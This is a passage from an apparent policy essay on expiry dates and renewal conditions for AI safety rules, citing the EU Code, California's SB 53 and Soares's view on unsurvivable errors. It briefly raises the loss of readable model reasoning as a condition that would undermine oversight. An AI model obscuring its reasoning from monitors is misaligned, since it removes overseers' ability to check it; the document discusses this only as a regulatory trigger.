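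The last safeguard is an expiry date, which would force a regulator to reconsider assumptions that one camp had written into a rule. The leaders of the EU drafting group recommended reviewing the Code at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend updates to SB 53 every year. But at the pace OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, a developer could release about twelve models before a two-year review.

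An expiry condition can trigger a new justification sooner than a fixed date would. Under the Code, developers must update a model's report when one of the conditions they listed comes true, and in most cases at least every six months for their most capable models. If a developer had relied on reading its model's reasoning and listed the loss of readable reasoning as a condition, that loss would require a new justification straight away. But because the developer writes the list, an optimistic developer may not think of the condition a pessimist would put first, so the regulator would do better to let critics propose conditions too.

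Renewal can also become a formality if the people who wrote a rule decide whether to keep it. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, such as a comparison of how reviewers expected the last few models to behave with how they did behave. Renewal works for errors that a society can survive and study. Soares expects the decisive error to be one it can't survive, so in his view a rule that expires in two years is no safer than a permanent one if a developer trains the dangerous model before the rule expires.
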